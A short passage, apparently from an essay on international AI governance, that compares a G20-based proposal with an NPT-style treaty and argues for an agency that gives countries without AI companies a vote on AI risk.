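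Burnham wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose governments are not democratically elected. It also leaves out most countries, including Paraguay, whose neighbours Argentina and Brazil are members. Belfield's treaty would be open to more countries, but it would resemble the NPT, in which most members accept restrictions while a few keep the dangerous technology. An agency could do better by giving countries without AI companies a vote on how much risk the others may impose. The nuclear states have never offered other countries such a vote over their arsenals.
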